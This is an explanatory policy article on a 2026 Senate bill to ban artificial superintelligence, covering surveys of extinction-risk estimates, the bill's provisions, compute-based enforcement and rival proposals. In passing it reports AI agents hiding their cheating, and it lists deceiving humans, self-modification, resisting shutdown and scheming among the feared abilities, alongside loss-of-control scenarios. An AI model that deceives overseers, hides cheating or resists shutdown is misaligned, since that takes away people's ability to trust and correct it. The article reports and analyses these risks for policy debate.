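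Only Hinton gave a probability of extinction. Musk predicted a loss of control, which people might survive. In the chamber, Sanders spoke of "a real possibility" that AI could escape human control and threaten humanity's existence. He went further on social media the same day, writing that AI's creators saw "a significant chance of eliminating our species" (Phillips, 2026, *Call Me A Radical*).

Hinton said in 2024 that his own estimate was above 50%, but that he gave a lower figure to account for people who thought the danger was smaller. Yann LeCun is one of those people. He also won the Turing Award, and has as good a claim as Hinton or Bengio to have created modern AI. Anyone who appeals to the creators of AI therefore has to say which ones, or find out what more researchers think.

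### What the surveys found

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023. All of them had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Katja Grace and her colleagues gave each person one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random:

| What AI researchers estimated, 2023 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
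| The chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The chance that people's inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% | 19.4% |
| The first question again, but limited to the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The median is the middle answer. The mean is much higher because a minority of researchers gave very large numbers. Between 38% and 51% of those surveyed, depending on the question, put the chance at 10% or more, so Hinton's estimate is high but far from eccentric.

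The median probability was twice as high for the second question as for the first. It should have been no higher, because the second question describes only one of the ways the first outcome could happen. Different people answered the two questions, but random assignment should have made the two sets of respondents similar, and the same team's 2022 survey had also produced these two medians. Researchers probably thought the disaster was more likely when the question explained how it would happen, because that made it easier to imagine.

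All three questions also combine extinction with disempowerment, so a future in which everyone is alive but machines make all the important decisions would count, even though that isn't "eliminating our species". Only about 15% of the researchers AI Impacts invited took part. Those who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply, but so may those who are tired of hearing such worries.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked more directly about extinction in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half of the 169 participants were experts on particular dangers, and half were superforecasters, who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests. They spent months exchanging arguments and could win money for persuading others. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left.

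| Median forecast for 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |

The experts' estimate of the chance of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters', and months of argument did little to narrow the gap. There are reasons to discount both estimates. People who already think AI is dangerous are more likely to become experts on its dangers. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that could be settled within a year or two, and that skill may not carry over to forecasts about 2100. Both groups also underestimated how fast AI would improve. In 2025 AI models reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and the experts had given it 8.6%. The experts'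 forecast was better, but that doesn't show that their extinction estimate is right.

The format of an answer can affect the result even more than the question does. In a separate experiment, the institute asked members of the public how likely AI was to cause extinction by 2100. When people answered with a percentage, the median was 5%. When others first saw examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and then completed the phrase "1 in X", the median was about one in 30 million. Most people rarely think about very small probabilities, and may write 5% when they mean "unlikely". AI researchers are presumably better with numbers, but they also answered in percentages.

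### What "a significant chance" leaves out

The word "significant" doesn't specify a probability. Someone could call a 1% chance of extinction significant because the loss would be so great, while someone else could reserve the word for 30%. The British intelligence assessment that accompanied Rishi Sunak's speech defines a 10 to 20% chance as "highly unlikely", so British officials would have used that phrase for the number Sanders called significant.

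The size of the risk matters for policy. A ban that halved the risk would lower it by 15 percentage points if it were 30%, but by only half a point if it were 1%. The ban would slow growth and delay medicine equally in both cases. Half a point would still matter a great deal when everyone's life is at stake, but a legislator who believed the lower figure would look harder for a measure that achieved most of the same reduction with less harm to growth and medicine.

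Sanders could have made his case more accurately by saying that many AI researchers put the chance of extinction or something comparably bad at 5% or more, and that estimates vary widely. That would still have been alarming, since no regulator would license an aircraft with a 5% chance of crashing.

### Do the companies gain from the alarm?

A common objection to warnings about AI catastrophe is that AI companies benefit when people think their products are powerful enough to end the world. Such warnings may attract investors and recruits, and may lead to rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Sanders is open to this objection because he quoted warnings from Amodei and Musk, which is a little awkward given that he also says nobody should trust "the multibillionaires who own the major AI companies".

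Sanders could reply that people are more believable when they admit something that hurts them, but his critics deny that the warnings hurt the companies. It is therefore better to look at people who gain less from the warnings, such as Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely, and Yoshua Bengio, a university professor.

At an event in Washington in April 2026, Sanders asked four academics from the United States and China whether Hinton was exaggerating, according to a transcript published by the China newsletter Pekingnology. All four thought such warnings were not overstated, and one, Max Tegmark, gave a higher estimate than Hinton's, as Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* reported. However, Sanders chose the panel, and Tegmark runs the institute behind the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The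 event showed that people outside AI companies and people outside the United States share the concern, but the views of four invited guests can't show how common it is.

Some employees have also supported limits on their employers. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who researches safety at OpenAI, endorsed the ban and said people "shouldn't be playing such games". At Google DeepMind, the software engineer Swante Scholz, speaking only for himself, thought the current path would most probably end in an existential catastrophe. Both statements appear in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report. Support for the ban is hard to explain as advertising for the industry, because the ban would prohibit the industry's main goal.

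Documents written for investors are another useful check. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and American law requires a company that sells shares to the public to describe the material risks in its prospectus. Investors can sue if it misleads them, so a company has a strong reason to disclose even dangers that might put buyers off. But lawyers also include remote dangers to prevent lawsuits. A warning in a prospectus is therefore decent evidence that a company takes a danger seriously enough to protect itself, but readers can't infer much from it about how likely the danger is.

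Even if the companies are exaggerating for profit, they could still be right. The objection is a good reason to rely on the surveys and on tests that outsiders can repeat, instead of on what company executives say. Those sources show that concern is widespread among researchers, but not that the probability of catastrophe is high.

### What the bill would prohibit

Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence between announcing the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and unveiling the bill on 23 September. The definition in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from the first announcement, included any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could have argued that this covered models already on sale.

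The later version is narrower. It covers AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

The later definition, by Sanders and Casar, still leaves a court to decide whether a system must outperform an average person or the best specialist, and how to count domains.

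The bill would also ban systems with what its sponsors call "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists these as a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions. This may be the most far-reaching part of the bill. Anthropic already treats some of its models as possibly able to help people make known biological weapons, and OpenAI's agents hid their cheating in July. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs, but a strict reading of the precursor rule could remove the leading models from the market.

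The other main provisions are:

- **A pause** on developing advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules and set up a way to review models.
- **A Department of Artificial Intelligence**, with a board of expert advisers. Developers would submit plans to it before starting work and would need its approval before releasing a system to the public.
- **Supervised removal** of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown commands, and destruction of any superintelligence that someone builds.
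- **Penalties** of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, a phrase that usually means dissolving them.
- **A foreign policy** of seeking a worldwide ban, through agreements with other countries and measures such as export controls.

President Donald Trump opposes new regulation, but the pause would continue until his officials created the department and wrote the rules. They would therefore have a reason to write weak rules quickly. Congress could prevent weak rules by putting minimum standards in the law itself.

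Sanders mentioned biological dangers too. In September he said AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of the Chernobyl nuclear disaster or a global pandemic. Those scales are very different, since Chernobyl killed about 30 people at first and perhaps several thousand later through cancer, while covid-19 killed millions. His office also said that AI had recently been used to create new viruses, and that this showed it could help develop weapons that might kill tens of millions. The best-known experiment of this kind, by researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford in 2025, produced viruses that infect bacteria, not people. The experiment is a reason to watch biological design tools, but its viruses are a long way from a weapon.

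### Could anyone enforce it?

Developers often don't know what a model can do until they have trained it, so a company might break a ban based on a model's abilities before either the company or the government realized it. The requirement to submit plans in advance would help, but officials would then have to predict a model's abilities from a plan.

Limits on computing power are easier to enforce. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China cap the number of calculations developers may use to train a model, and check compliance by tracking AI chips. This could work because training a large model takes so many chips. A single chip that performs 400 trillion calculations a second would need about 8,000 years to train a model with 10²⁶ calculations, a common legal threshold.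 To finish in three months, a developer would need about 32,000 such chips, and the building and power supply for them would be hard to hide.

A fixed cap on computing power becomes less strict every year because researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount. The proposal therefore also restricts dangerous research, which is harder to observe because a few people can do it with much less equipment.

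Models that anyone can download are another gap, because an approval system could prevent their release but not undo it. The day before Sanders spoke, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos presented Ergo, a large model of this kind.

### China, Reagan and Gorbachev

The usual objection to a pause is that China would carry on. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a version of this argument before the April event, writing that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Responsible Statecraft, an online foreign-policy magazine, reports that Bessent also attacked Sanders for inviting foreigners to tell Americans how to regulate AI.

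Sanders replies that rivals can make agreements. He told the Associated Press that Ronald Reagan, an "arch-conservative", understood that he had to sit down with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev and work out a nuclear treaty. Sanders thought today's two rivals could do the same for AI.

That history supports Sanders's call for an international agreement, but not his plan to pause American development before China has agreed to anything. In 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles, and inspectors from each country watched the other destroy them. But the United States had first deployed new missiles of its own in Europe, and it gave them up only in exchange for Soviet ones. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, object to a compulsory pause at home without an international deal. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei both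 said early in 2026 that they would support slowing down if others did too, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's office.

Sanders could also point to Trump's claim of a large American lead. Such a lead might allow for a short pause but would not justify an indefinite one, and the bill sets no end date other than the completion of the rules.

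It is also unclear whether China wants such an agreement. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University sat on Sanders's panel in April and agreed that the warnings were not overstated, but he opposed a slowdown at the Hong Kong forum. These views are consistent, since someone can accept Sanders's warnings and still reject his conclusion.

### Two narrower proposals

Other senators had tried to deal with extreme risks without banning anything permanently. In April 2024 the Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, the Democrat Jack Reed and the independent Angus King published a framework on biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear dangers from AI. It left out jobs, bias and most other effects of the technology. That December the framework led to a bill, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). The bill lapsed two weeks later when that Congress ended,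 and Romney retired.

In September 2025 the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed that the Department of Energy test advanced AI. Companies that released a model without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day. According to Congress Docket, a website that summarises bills, their list of "adverse" incidents goes beyond weapons to include loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure and scheming by AI systems.

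| | Romney and colleagues, 2024 | Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025 | Sanders and Casar, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10²⁶ calculations in training, for general models or those meant for work in the four dangerous fields | More than 10²⁶ calculations in training, unless Congress approves a new definition | Mainly what a system can do |
| Duties | Notify the government before training, add safeguards, get a licence before release | Give the government information and let it test the model before release | Stop advanced development until rules exist, then get approval |
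| Permanent ban | No | No | Yes, on superintelligence |
| Fate by early December 2026 | Lapsed in January 2025 | Apparently passed by neither chamber; lapses in January 2027 | Not passed; Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January 2027 |

If a law's threshold is based on computing power, a company knows in advance whether the law applies to it. But such a threshold can miss specialised biological models, which need far less computing power than a chatbot. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump later revoked, therefore set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

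The narrower proposals are easier to justify on current evidence, because testing is worthwhile whether the chance of catastrophe is 0.4% or 20%, and the results would help show which figure is more accurate. They offer less protection if the most worried researchers are right, since a model could be dangerous inside the company before anyone tests it for release. The Romney framework partly addresses this risk by requiring notice before training.

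Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI also favour something short of a ban, writing on 30 November that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. Their proposal resembles the approval system in Sanders's bill but omits the initial pause, and it could be the basis for a compromise.

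Any of these bills would be hard to enact, since Trump can veto it and Congress can override him only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Sanders told his colleagues that midterm voters had responded well to candidates who opposed the advance of AI "in every part of this country". Senators from both parties have so far backed the narrower bills, which have less ambitious aims than his.

### Sanders's answers to the five questions

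1. **Harm:** human extinction above all. He also named lost jobs, harm to children, and damage to privacy and democracy, and in September he mentioned a disaster on the scale of a pandemic.
2. **Route:** mainly loss of control, once AI becomes smarter than people. The bill also covers misuse, through its rule on help with weapons.
3. **Likelihood:** "a real possibility" in the speech and "a significant chance" on social media. The only figure he gave was Hinton's 10 to 20%, against medians of 5% or 10% in the AI Impacts survey.
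4. **Evidence:** the statements of prominent scientists and company heads, together with the incidents of 2026.
5. **Action:** a pause on advanced AI until a new department has written safety rules, a permanent ban on superintelligence, and agreements to extend the ban to other countries.
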